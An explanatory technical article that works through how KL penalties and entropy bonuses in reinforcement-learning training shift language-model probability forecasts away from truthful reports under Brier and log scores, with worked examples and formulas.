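# How KL penalties and entropy bonuses bias probability forecasts trained by reinforcement learning

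## Scoring rules, policies and the two added terms

A probability forecast answers a question about the future with a number, such as a 70 percent chance, instead of yes or no. Several research groups now train large language models to make these forecasts by reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers, a reward formula scores each one, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward is usually a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best average score when they report the probability they believe.

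Training recipes often add two more terms to that reward. A KL penalty discourages the model from drifting away from a reference model, usually the one that training started from, and an entropy bonus encourages randomness in its answers. Neither term measures accuracy, so the forecast with the highest total reward may not be the honest one. The difference between these two forecasts is a bias, and its size depends on the weight of the added terms relative to the score.

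In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) asked models whether the Trump administration would announce, before 1 March 2026, that it was suspending or ending its 50 percent tariffs on imports from India. The models saw only news from before 15 January, and later articles resolved the question. Suppose a forecaster reads that news and believes the chance of an announcement is 90 percent. This probability is the belief, p, and the probability the forecaster states is the report, q. The outcome is 1 if the announcement comes and 0 if it does not.

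### Two scores that reward the truth

The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome. Lower is better, so training uses its negative as the reward. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and the log score to Good in 1952.

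With a belief of 0.9, the forecaster expects a Brier score of 0.9 × (1 − q)² + 0.1 × q² and a log score of 0.9 × ln q + 0.1 × ln(1 − q). For a few possible reports this gives:

| Report | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1000 | minus infinity |
| 95% | 0.0925 | −0.346 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | −0.325 |
| 87% | 0.0909 | −0.329 |
| 80% | 0.1000 | −0.362 |
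| 50% | 0.2500 | −0.693 |

Reporting the true probability gives the best expected score in both columns, and the algebra shows that this holds for any probability, not just 0.9. The expected Brier score equals p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster cannot change, and the second is zero only when q = p. The slope of the expected log score with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is also zero only when q = p. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score proper if no report beats the forecaster's belief in expectation, and strictly proper if no other report ties with it either, so both scores are strictly proper.

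Definitions of the Brier score differ by a factor of two. Gneiting and Raftery add the squared errors on "yes" and "no", which doubles every figure in the table. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that multiplying a score by a positive constant doesn't change which report is best, but this holds only when the score is the sole incentive. When there is also a penalty of fixed size, doubling the score halves the penalty's relative weight.

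### Calibration

A score applies to a single forecast, while calibration is a property of many forecasts taken together. In the plain version that Band, Li and colleagues (2024) give in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, a forecaster is calibrated if 40 percent of the cases to which it assigns a 40 percent probability come true.

The common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, often ten, and finds the gap in each bin between the average forecast and the share of events that happened. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin. Suppose a model forecasts 20 percent for 60 events, 18 of which happen, and 70 percent for 40 events, 26 of which happen. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Turtel and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.110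 for an untrained model (GPT-OSS-120B), 0.057 after training on the Brier score and 0.043 after training on the log score.

A poor forecaster can have a low ECE. In the test set, 28.5 percent of the events happened, so a program that forecast 28.5 percent for every event would have an ECE of zero. Its Brier score would be 0.204, worse than the untrained model's 0.186.

### One training step

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing an action in a given situation. In *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chi, Chen and Wei (2025) write it as the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the answer it writes. A model asked twice about the Indian tariffs may reason differently each time, and answer 70 percent once and 85 percent the other time. A policy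 therefore gives a spread of reports for each question.

In their 2026 experiment, Turtel and colleagues trained the model on 32 questions at a time. For each question, the model wrote eight answers, each with some reasoning and a final probability. The training program scored each answer against the known outcome and subtracted the group's average score. It then adjusted the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. This comparison within a group is the core of GRPO (group relative policy optimization).

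A single outcome does not teach honesty, as a smaller example shows. Take four answers and the Brier reward:

| Report | Score minus group average if the event happens | If it does not happen | Average when the chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −0.085 | +0.215 | −0.055 |
| 70% | −0.015 | +0.085 | −0.005 |
| 80% | +0.035 | −0.065 | +0.025 |
| 90% | +0.065 | −0.235 | +0.035 |

The step favors the highest available report if the event happens and the lowest if it does not. When the event happens, a report of 99 percent would have scored even better. These opposing effects balance at the true frequency only over many questions of the same kind.

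Subtracting the average is harmless because it leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged and only shrinks the update, by a quarter with four answers and by an eighth with eight. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *AlphaBet*, where they trained a forecasting agent that searches for its own news. The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which can shift the probability that training aims at. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that 39.3 percent of forecasts fell in the outermost bins, 0–10 and 90–100 percent, when they kept the division, and 7.9 percent when they dropped it. This distortion is separate from the two added terms, and both teams removed it from their later recipes.

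### The full objective

With both terms included, training looks for the policy that maximizes

expected score − β × KL + λ × entropy

where the coefficients β and λ set how much each term counts. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the policy from the reference model. To compute it, take each possible output, multiply its probability under the policy by the logarithm of the ratio between that probability and the reference model's, and add up the results. It is zero if the two agree everywhere and grows as they part. Entropy is minus the sum of each probability times its own logarithm: zero for a policy that always gives the same output, and largest for one that spreads its probability evenly.

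Suppose the model can give only three reports on the tariff question: 70, 80 or 90 percent. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After some training the policy has moved to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Then

KL = 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.275

entropy = −(0.2 × ln 0.2 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.5 × ln 0.5) = 1.030

and the highest entropy that three reports allow is ln 3, or 1.099. The next table compares this policy with the reference model and with one that always reports the believed 90 percent. The last column sets both coefficients to 0.01, a round number for illustration, and uses the negative Brier score as the reward.

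| Policy | Expected Brier score | KL | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.113 | 0 | 1.030 | −0.103 |
| Partly trained | 0.101 | 0.275 | 1.030 | −0.093 |
| Always 90% | 0.090 | 1.609 | 0 | −0.106 |

The honest policy has the best score but the worst total. Even without the entropy bonus, its total is still lower than the partly trained policy's, at −0.106 compared with −0.104.

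The two terms also overlap. The KL divergence includes the negative of the policy's entropy, so a KL penalty with weight β acts as an entropy bonus of the same weight plus a reward for outputs that are likely under the reference model. Adding a separate entropy bonus with weight λ raises the total weight on entropy to β + λ.

The example is simplified because it treats the final number as the model's whole output. In practice, the model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how implementations estimate the penalty at each token from the difference in log-probabilities and spread it along the text. Most of those tokens are part of the reasoning, not the forecast.

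### Why trainers add the terms

The KL penalty in language-model training comes from work with human raters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a second model to predict which texts people would prefer and used its predictions as the reward. They warned that without a constraint, the policy would write incoherent text that still earned a high reward. The penalty kept the text fluent and on topic, kept the policy in the range where the predicted preferences were reliable, and preserved some variety. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that as the constraint was loosened, people liked the summaries more at first, then less, until the predicted preferences were negatively correlated with the real ones.

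Part of this rationale does not apply to forecasting, because the reward depends on the event's outcome rather than on a learned model of human preferences that the policy could exploit. Fluency and stability remain reasons to use the penalty. Working on mathematical problems, Lee, Kang and Hwang (2026) describe it in *SAGE* as an anchor that keeps a model from overfitting to sparse rewards. Forecasting runs can also go wrong in that way. Turtel and colleagues (2025) saw answers that switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or broke off into fragments. Those runs already had a KL penalty and an entropy bonus, but these were not enough, so the team added checks that deducted reward for gibberish.

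Other researchers omit the KL penalty. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) did so in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, where they trained models to state their confidence in their own answers. Turtel and colleagues (2026) also left it out, and they explained that it would make the model trade forecast quality against closeness to the reference model.

The entropy bonus is older and comes from game-playing and robotics. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) credits the idea to Williams and Peng in 1991 and reports that it improved exploration by keeping policies from settling too early on one mediocre course of action. Some spread is also useful when training forecasts with GRPO. If all eight answers to a question are 70 percent, every score equals the group average, so the scores give no signal for changing the forecast, even if the true probability is 90 percent.

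It is less clear whether a bonus is a good way to get that spread. In *Magistral* (2025), Mistral AI's report on its reasoning model, the same bonus coefficient let entropy fall in training on mathematics alone but made it explode when the data also included programming. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds strong results both with and without a bonus.

### The score is nearly flat around the truth

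The coefficients on these terms are usually small, but their effect may not be, because a slightly wrong report barely worsens the expected Brier score. A misreport adds (q − p)² to that score, so an error of 0.1 adds 0.01, an error of 0.03 adds 0.0009, and an error of 0.01 adds 0.0001. In the first table, for example, moving the report from 90 to 87 percent worsens the expected score only from 0.0900 to 0.0909.

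The log score penalizes misreporting more steeply. Gneiting and Raftery show that its expected loss from misreporting is also a KL divergence, between the belief p and the report q. For small errors, this loss is about (q − p)² / (2p(1 − p)), so it still shrinks with the square of the error. It is twice the squared error at a belief of 50 percent, 5.6 times at 90 and about 50 times at 99. A forecaster with extreme beliefs therefore loses much more by misreporting under the log score.

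The expected Brier score is flat at the forecaster's belief, but an added term need not be. Suppose the term adds 0.06 to the reward for each full unit the report moves away from the belief. A move of three percentage points then adds 0.0018, while the Brier score lowers the expected reward by 0.0009. The sum of the two peaks at this three-point move. In general, a term that adds g per unit shifts the best report by g/2.

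The flatness also makes such a bias hard to notice afterwards. If a perfectly calibrated model moved all its forecasts three points toward 50 percent, its average Brier score would rise by 0.0009. The log-trained and Brier-trained models of Turtel and colleagues differed by 0.0005 on 965 test questions, so a change of that size could easily be mistaken for an ordinary difference between training runs. The ECE would rise from zero to about 0.03, because it averages the gaps between forecasts and observed frequencies without squaring them.

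## What counts as a truthful forecast from a trained model

We can say that an added term biases a forecast only if we know what the unbiased forecast would have been. A person who shades a forecast has a private opinion to compare it with, but asking a language model for its private opinion only produces another report. The model's belief is therefore the probability it would report if the scoring rule were its only incentive, which depends on the effect of training on the score alone.

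### The belief that training aims at

Suppose a model has learned nothing that distinguishes 100 questions about tariff reversals, so it gives them all the same probability, q. If 30 of the reversals happen, the average Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 + (q − 0.3)², which is lowest at q = 0.3. Training on the score therefore pulls forecasts toward the outcome frequency among questions that the model cannot tell apart. That frequency is the model's belief, p, and a forecast is truthful if it equals p.

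The model's belief changes as it learns to tell questions apart. If half of those reversals had a 50 percent chance and the other half 10 percent, a model that learned to separate them would report 50 and 10, and its average Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.17. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that rewards based only on outcomes may, in some set-ups, instead encourage a model to give every question the overall base rate. Such a model would be truthful in this sense but nearly useless. The frequency also has to be taken over new questions, because a model that memorizes the training questions can put each one in its own group, where the frequency is always 0 or 1.

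Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, built the grouping into the reward. Their model estimated a team's chance of winning an American football game in progress. Rewarding it on the result of the single game failed, partly because one result is a noisy target, so they replaced that target with the share of past games that teams had won from similar states. A 7-billion-parameter model then became as well calibrated as the betting market. The market still had a slightly better Brier score, which the researchers attribute to live information that the model did not have. Two calibrated forecasters can give different probabilities for the same event because one can distinguish more situations than the other.

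If the belief depended only on the model and its information, every strictly proper score would train the same forecasts, but in practice the forecasts differ somewhat. In the 2026 experiment of Turtel and colleagues, the log-trained and Brier-trained models differed in ECE, and each did best on the score it was trained on. The Brier-trained model was also best at ranking events that happened above events that did not. The models generated different amounts of text during training, so the choice of score may not be the only cause of these differences. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, studied models that state their confidence in their own answers. Some of their rewards penalize slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Truthful reporting is optimal under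 nearly all of these rewards, yet the trained models tended to err in the direction that was penalized less.

The definition is exact only for a model that has finished learning and distinguishes a fixed set of cases. The calculations below assume such a model. For a real model, the nearest equivalent to p is the forecast it would give after the same training without the KL penalty or entropy bonus.

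"Truthful" could also mean that the forecast follows from the model's written reasoning. Singh and colleagues found that ordinary training corrupts this reasoning. Blocking the training signal from the reasoning text let them preserve reasoning from which the forecast follows. "Truthful" could instead mean that the forecast agrees with the model's internal states. Researchers study these states with probes, small models trained to read a quantity from a network's activations. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) applies probes to forecasting models.

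A forecast can be truthful by outcome frequency but not by the model's reasoning or a probe. Suppose a model reports 70 percent on a group of questions of which 70 percent come true, while its reasoning supports 90 percent and a probe gives 80 percent. The forecast is truthful by outcome frequency, but it is 20 points too low by the reasoning and 10 points too low by the probe. These gaps could exist without any KL penalty or entropy bonus, so measuring bias from the reasoning or the probe would mix the effects of those two terms with other effects of training.

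### What an added term does to the best report

Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and reports it. For the negative Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), and for the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Armantier and Treich (2010), in *Eliciting Beliefs*, use a standard result that expresses any proper score for a yes-or-no event through this one function. A forecaster who reports q receives G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q) if the event happens and G(q) − qG′(q) if it does not. Weighting the two by p and 1 − p gives

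expected score = G(q) + (p − q)G′(q)

and differentiating with respect to q gives

slope = G′(q) + (p − q)G″(q) − G′(q) = G″(q)(p − q)

G″ is positive for the scores used here, so the expected reward rises as q moves toward p from either side, and its slope is zero only at p. Tan and colleagues prove the same condition in a different form. The slope of the reward for a correct answer divided by q − 1 must equal the slope of the reward for a wrong answer divided by q, and both ratios are −G″(q).

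Adding a term f(q) that depends on the report but not on the outcome changes the slope of the total to G″(q)(p − q) + f′(q), which equals f′(p) at the truthful report. Unless f′(p) is zero, some report slightly above or below p gives a higher total. The truth stays optimal at every belief only if f′ is zero everywhere, which means f is constant. No choice of strictly proper score avoids this, because the score's own slope is always zero at the truth.

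A term that depends on the outcome but not on the report doesn't change which report is best. For example, a bonus of 10 points whenever the event happens adds 10p to the expected total whatever the forecaster reports.

Some terms that look like exceptions are constant over all the forecasts that matter. Band and colleagues trained a model to write paragraphs, and scored the probabilities that a second model gave to possible answers after reading them. Those probabilities didn't have to add up to one, and inflating them all by 10 percent would have raised the log score by ln 1.1, or about 0.095. So they deducted λ times the distance between the sum and one. They set λ (here not an entropy coefficient) above 1, so the deduction for the same inflation lowers the score by more than 0.1. The deduction is zero for every forecast that adds up to one, so it favors none of them. They also used a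 KL penalty, which is not constant over these forecasts.

The size of the bias follows from setting the total slope to zero. The best report satisfies q − p = f′(q)/G″(q), and for a small term this is approximately

shift = f′(p)/G″(p)

G″ is 2 for the Brier score, which gives the shift of half the slope found earlier, and 1/(p(1 − p)) for the log score. With the same slope of 0.06 as before, but downward (f′ = −0.06), the two scores compare as follows:

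| Belief | Downward shift, Brier score | Downward shift, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.0 points | 1.5 points |
| 70% | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 90% | 3.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 99% | 3.0 points | 0.06 points |

The approximation is good at this size. For the log score at 90 percent, the formula gives a shift of 0.54 points, and the exact shift is 0.57. The approximation gets worse as f becomes steeper or more curved. Real penalties don't have a constant slope, and one that steepens near 0 and 100 percent can cancel part of the log score's advantage there.

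### Human forecasters with something else at stake

Economists faced a related problem when they began paying people for forecasts. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) explains that a proper score elicits the true belief of anyone who values each extra dollar as much as the last. If the forecaster's utility is nonlinear in money, the report can be wrong even when the forecaster has no other stake in the event, although this error disappears as the payments shrink toward zero. An outside stake can distort the report further.

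Risk aversion pulls reports toward 50 percent because a report closer to 50 narrows the gap between the two possible payments. For example, if the payment is 1 minus the squared error and the forecaster values money by its square root, a forecaster who believes the probability is 90 percent does best to report about 83 percent. Armantier and Treich prove that risk-averse reports move toward 50 percent under every proper score that pays the same for a 50 percent report whether or not the event happens. They also show that a bonus for the event lowers a risk-averse person's report. The bonus makes extra money worth less when the event happens, so the forecaster shifts some of the scoring payment to the case where it does not.

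In a 2009 experiment in Ouagadougou, 301 current and former university students reported probabilities for 30 events, decided by two ten-sided dice, by choosing among payments. The true probabilities were known, so any bias was visible. In the control group, reports were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, with the switch near 50 percent. Paying bonuses lowered the reports on likely events, though by less than the theory predicted. When participants could also bet on the event, they tended to bet heavily on likely events and report lower probabilities for them, so that the forecast payment would offset some of the loss if the bet failed. In theory, such a bet can make the report the same across a whole range of beliefs.

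The standard theory does not explain all of the bias. *Lossed in translation* describes an earlier experiment in which 93 people gave a probability of exactly 50% over three times as often as they should have. Risk aversion in the usual model does not account for this pattern. The experiment comes from Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), whose *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians* corrects forecasts for each person's attitude to risk.

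A policy trained to maximize its average reward is risk-neutral, like someone who values every dollar equally. Hedging against a bad outcome does not raise its average reward, and a bonus tied to the event would not change its best report. (Dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as the original GRPO does, breaks this equivalence.) A KL penalty or an entropy bonus therefore distorts forecasts by penalizing or rewarding the report itself, rather than through risk aversion.

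This difference reverses the effect of higher pay. When Armantier and Treich multiplied the payments by ten, to a maximum slightly above a graduate's average monthly starting salary, the bias grew. With a fixed added term, multiplying the score by ten also multiplies G″ by ten and cuts the shift to about a tenth. Language model trainers also have an advantage over these experimenters because they choose the added terms and know their coefficients. Armantier and Treich cite a result by Karni and Safra that rules out a broad class of methods for unbiased elicitation when the experimenter cannot observe the forecaster's stakes.

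### Written forecasts and token-probability forecasts

So far q has been a single number. How it relates to the policy depends on how the model gives its forecast.

With a written forecast, the model writes a probability such as "70%" as part of its answer, as in the 2025 runs of Turtel and colleagues. The policy is then a distribution over reports. Its expected Brier score has three parts:

p(1 − p) + (average report − p)² + variance of the reports

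The partly trained policy described earlier reports 70, 80 and 90 percent with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 when the belief is 90 percent. Its average report is 83 percent, which adds 0.0049 to the unavoidable expected loss of 0.09, and the spread of its reports adds another 0.0061. Averaging many answers to the same question would remove the 0.0061 but not the 0.0049. If the score is the only incentive, the best policy always reports the belief, p. Tan and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, a policy that can write only whole percentages should choose one of the two nearest to p.

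With a token-probability forecast, the model answers "Yes" or "No", and the forecast is the probability that the policy gives to "Yes". A policy that says "Yes" 70 percent of the time is making one forecast of 70 percent, whereas a policy whose written forecasts vary is making several. The two formats also need different rewards. If a token-probability model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its expected reward is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). This is linear in q with slope 2p − 1, so any belief p above 50 percent pushes the forecast q to 100 percent. Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026), in *Narrow Decision Models*, likewise expect a model trained on such a reward to be overconfident.

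They also describe a small change that fixes this, taken from an open-source decision model. The program samples an answer, gives 1 or 0 for correctness, and subtracts the probability that the policy had given to that answer. Suppose the belief is 90 percent and the policy says "Yes" 60 percent of the time. A sampled "Yes" earns 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 on average, and a sampled "No" earns 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, so training makes "Yes" more likely. REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, weights the change in each answer's probability by its reward. For a general q, the expected update is

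(p − q) × change in q + (q − p) × change in (1 − q) = 2(p − q) × change in q

The factor 2(p − q) is the slope of the expected negative Brier score, which is G″(q)(p − q) with G″ = 2. The forecast therefore stops moving only when it equals the belief. Antunes and colleagues describe the update as half the Brier gradient because their Brier score adds the squared errors on both answers.

The method works only because REINFORCE treats each reward as a fixed number, even though the subtracted probability depends on the policy. If p is the forecaster's belief and q is the reported probability, the average reward is (p − q)(2q − 1), which is highest at q = (p + ½)/2. A forecaster who maximized it would report 70 percent when they believed 90 percent. A reward can therefore train truthful forecasts without being a proper score, so the update rule has to be checked along with the reward.

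Antunes and colleagues recommend such sampling only when the trainer learns nothing about the answers the model did not give. After a yes-or-no event resolves, the trainer knows whether each answer was correct, and can apply the Brier or log score directly to the token probability. This has the same optimum as sampling and avoids its noise.

The shift formula applies directly to token-probability forecasts when "Yes" or "No" is the whole output, because the KL penalty and the entropy bonus then depend only on q. For written forecasts, both terms depend on the probabilities of all the reports the model might write. A policy that always writes "50 percent" for a question has zero entropy, while a token-probability forecast of 50 percent has the highest entropy possible with two answers.

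## How a KL penalty moves the forecast

Suppose the reference model usually answers a question with about 60 percent, while the trained model's belief is 90 percent. The policy that maximizes expected reward minus the KL penalty gives a forecast between the two, and for written forecasts a short formula shows where.

### The policy with the highest total

Let S(q) be the expected score of report q, and let ref(q) and policy(q) be the probabilities with which the reference model and the policy write q. With a KL penalty and no entropy bonus, training maximizes the sum over all reports of

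policy(q) × [S(q) − β ln(policy(q)/ref(q))]

The solution takes the reference model's probability for each report and multiplies it by an exponential of the score:

best(q) = ref(q) × exp(S(q)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check the solution, solve this equation for the score, which gives S(q) = β ln Z + β ln(best(q)/ref(q)), and put the result into the objective. The reference terms cancel and leave

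β ln Z − β × (KL divergence of the policy from best)

The first part does not depend on the policy. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals best, so no other policy does as well. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) calls this result well known. Notation varies, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) writes the coefficient as 1/β, so a large β in its formulas means a weak penalty.

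In the earlier three-report example, the reference model writes 70, 80 and 90 percent with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the belief is 90 percent, and β is 0.01. Under the Brier score, the formula's exponential factors for these reports are in the ratio 0.018 to 0.368 to 1, so the best policy writes them with probabilities 0.03, 0.35 and 0.63. Its average report is 86 percent. Its total, the expected score minus the KL penalty, is −0.101, compared with −0.104 for the partly trained policy and −0.106 for the policy that always reports 90 percent.

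Under this formula, reports with equal expected scores keep the ratio they had in the reference model, a point that Nicolicioiu and colleagues make about equally correct answers. For example, at a belief of 90 percent, reports of 85 and 95 have the same expected Brier score. If the reference model writes 85 three times as often as 95, so does the best policy, and its average falls below 90. A report that the reference model never writes keeps a probability of zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) states that one such method can only preserve or reweight what the frozen reference already contains.

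The policy becomes fully truthful only if β is zero or the reference model already reports p every time. Similarly, *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that for right-or-wrong answers, the best policy is still wrong some of the time with any positive β and an imperfect reference model.

### The Brier score and the reference weight

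Under the Brier score, S(q) equals −(q − p)² plus a constant, so the exponential factor is proportional to exp(−(q − p)²/β). This is a bell curve centered on the belief p with variance β/2. When β is small, the curve is narrow and only reports close to p keep much probability. As β grows, the curve widens until it barely changes the reference model's probabilities.

If the reference model's reports also follow a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s, the product of the two curves is a third bell curve. Its mean is

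average report = (1 − w)p + wm, where w = (β/2) / (β/2 + s²)

The average report moves a fraction w, the reference weight, of the way from the belief to the reference mean. The variance of the reports is w × s². Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets KL-penalized reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior.

Take a belief of 90 percent and a reference model whose reports have a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points. The calculation gives:

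| β | Reference weight w | Average report | Standard deviation of reports | Brier loss from the shifted average | Brier loss from scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 88.6% | 2.2 points | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |
| 0.005 | 0.20 | 84.0% | 4.5 points | 0.0036 | 0.0020 |
| 0.04 | 0.67 | 70.0% | 8.2 points | 0.0400 | 0.0067 |

These figures are calculated without the 100 percent upper limit on reports. In all three rows, the bell curve puts less than 0.02 percent of its probability above that limit, so including it would not visibly change the figures.

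The last two columns separate the bias from the scatter, which a user can average away. For a single forecast, the bias adds w²(p − m)² to the loss and the scatter adds ws², so the bias adds more once w exceeds s²/(p − m)². In this example, that threshold is w = 1/9, or β = 0.0025.

The policy's average report depends on the spread of the reference model's forecasts as well as their mean. A reference model that gives nearly the same wrong answer every time pulls the policy much closer to that answer than one whose answers vary. If s were 5 points instead of 10, a β of 0.005 would give a reference weight of 0.5 and an average report of 75 percent. If s were 20 points, the weight would be 0.06 and the average 88.2 percent.

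The earlier shift formula gives a similar result. For a single report, the penalty acts like adding the term f(q) = β ln ref(q) to the reward, and for a bell-shaped reference this term has slope β(m − q)/s². With β at 0.005, the slope at the belief is −0.15. The formula halves the slope to get the shift, which gives 7.5 points downward. The exact shift is only 6 points because the slope shrinks as the report moves toward m.

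Some of the rewards that Tan and colleagues study multiply the Brier score by a factor k, which gives the bell curve a variance of β/(2k). Setting k to one half therefore has the same effect as doubling β from 0.005 to 0.01, which lowers the average report from 84 to 80 percent.

The scale of the score also explains why a KL coefficient that is harmless in mathematics can be large in forecasting. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) analyzes a case where a question has one right and one wrong answer and GRPO compares answers in pairs. It shows that the right answer ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β, or 96 percent when β is 0.04. The reward separates the two answers by a wide margin in that case, whereas a forecast that is 10 percentage points off loses only 0.01 in expected Brier score, a quarter of that β.

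### The log score

Under the log score the exponential factor becomes q^(p/β) × (1 − q)^((1 − p)/β). A Beta distribution, a standard family of curves on the range from 0 to 1, has the same form: its density is proportional to q^(a − 1) × (1 − q)^(b − 1), and its mean is a/(a + b). If the reference model's reports follow a Beta(a, b) distribution, the best policy's reports follow another one, with

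average report = (p + βa) / (1 + β(a + b))

The result is the same as pooling two sets of events. The first set has 1/β events, of which a share p happened, and the second has a + b events, of which a happened. If β = 0.005, p = 0.9 and a = b = 25, then 180 of the 200 events in the first set happened, and 25 of the 50 in the second. The pooled frequency is 205 out of 250, or 82 percent.

A Beta(25, 25) reference has a mean of 50 percent and a standard deviation of 7 points, so it is further from the belief and narrower than the reference in the running example. For a fairer comparison with the Brier score, the third column below uses Beta(13.8, 9.2), which has a mean of 60 percent and a standard deviation of 10 points.

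| β | Brier score, running example | Log score, same mean and spread | Log score, Beta(25, 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88.6% | 89.3% | 88.1% |
| 0.005 | 84.0% | 86.9% | 82.0% |
| 0.04 | 70.0% | 75.6% | 63.3% |

With matching references, the log score about halves the bias at the two smaller coefficients, because it penalizes misreports more steeply. The formula assumes the exact log score. Ye and colleagues point out that the score is no longer proper if it treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. A forecaster who gives an event a probability of 0.0005 then gets a better expected score by reporting zero.

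A KL penalty can distort forecasts much more under other proper scores. In their 2026 comparison, Turtel and colleagues also trained on a score called Beta(8,8), which concentrates its variation near 50 percent. By the standard definition of the Beta family, this score's curvature G″ at 90 percent is less than a thousandth of its curvature at 50 percent. Their runs had no KL penalty, but with one, the score could have done almost nothing to keep confident forecasts from shifting.

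### What reasoning text changes

The KL penalty usually covers the reasoning that a model writes before its forecast, as well as the number itself.

The KL penalty on a whole response splits into two parts. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan prove that when outputs fall into two separate groups, the divergence is the sum of one part for the groups' shares and another for the differences within each group. The same algebra works when each group contains all responses that end in the same number. The first part is then the divergence between the policy's and the reference model's distributions of reported numbers, and the second measures how much the policy has changed the reasoning that leads to each number. The score depends only on the number, so the best policy leaves the second part at zero. It changes how often it reports each number but keeps the reference model's distribution of reasoning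 for that number.

The best policy is therefore equivalent to drawing responses from the reference model and keeping each with probability exp(−(q − p)²/β). In the running example with a β of 0.005, this filter would keep about one response in 80. The spread s in the formula for w is the reference model's overall spread, including variation from different lines of reasoning.

Most of that variation probably disappears once the reasoning is written, because reasoning that supports a 60 percent chance rarely ends with "90%". Suppose the reference model's number varies by only 3 points for a given piece of reasoning, and differences in reasoning account for the rest of the 10 points. With a β of 0.005 and a penalty on the whole response, the average report is still 84 percent. The reasoning the policy writes would lead the reference model to report about 82 percent on average, and the policy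 adds the other 2 points when it writes the number.

The result changes if the trainer blocks the training signal from the reasoning, as Singh and colleagues did to preserve it. The policy can then change only the number, and the relevant reference is the narrow one with a spread of 3 points. The reference weight at a β of 0.005 rises from 0.20 to 0.74, and the average report drops to 68 percent. (If the trainer removed the penalty from the reasoning but still trained it, the bias could vanish, because the policy could choose reasoning that already leads to 90.)

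Much training code falls between these cases. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that a penalty computed token by token in the loss gives only part of the correct gradient, because it ignores how each token affects the divergence of later tokens. When a model reasons before giving a forecast, the training signal for the reasoning then includes the score of the final number but not the penalty at that number.

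The table gives the average report in all three cases. The calculation treats the reasoning as a single choice, uses bell curves throughout, and assumes that the belief stays at 90 percent regardless of the reasoning.

| β | Penalty on the whole response | Token-by-token penalty that ignores later tokens | Reasoning frozen, penalty on the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 88.6% | 86.8% | 79.3% |
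| 0.005 | 84.0% | 82.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.04 | 70.0% | 69.7% | 61.3% |

Ignoring later tokens adds at most about 2 points of bias here, while freezing the reasoning adds 9 to 16 points. The 3-point figure is an assumption, and a trainer can measure the actual value by sampling the reference model's final number many times after the same reasoning.

### Token-probability forecasts

When the forecast is the policy's probability of answering "Yes", the policy has only two outputs and the exponential formula no longer applies. That formula needs a separate score for each output, but here the score depends on the policy's probabilities. The best forecast is instead found by setting the slope of the penalized objective to zero.

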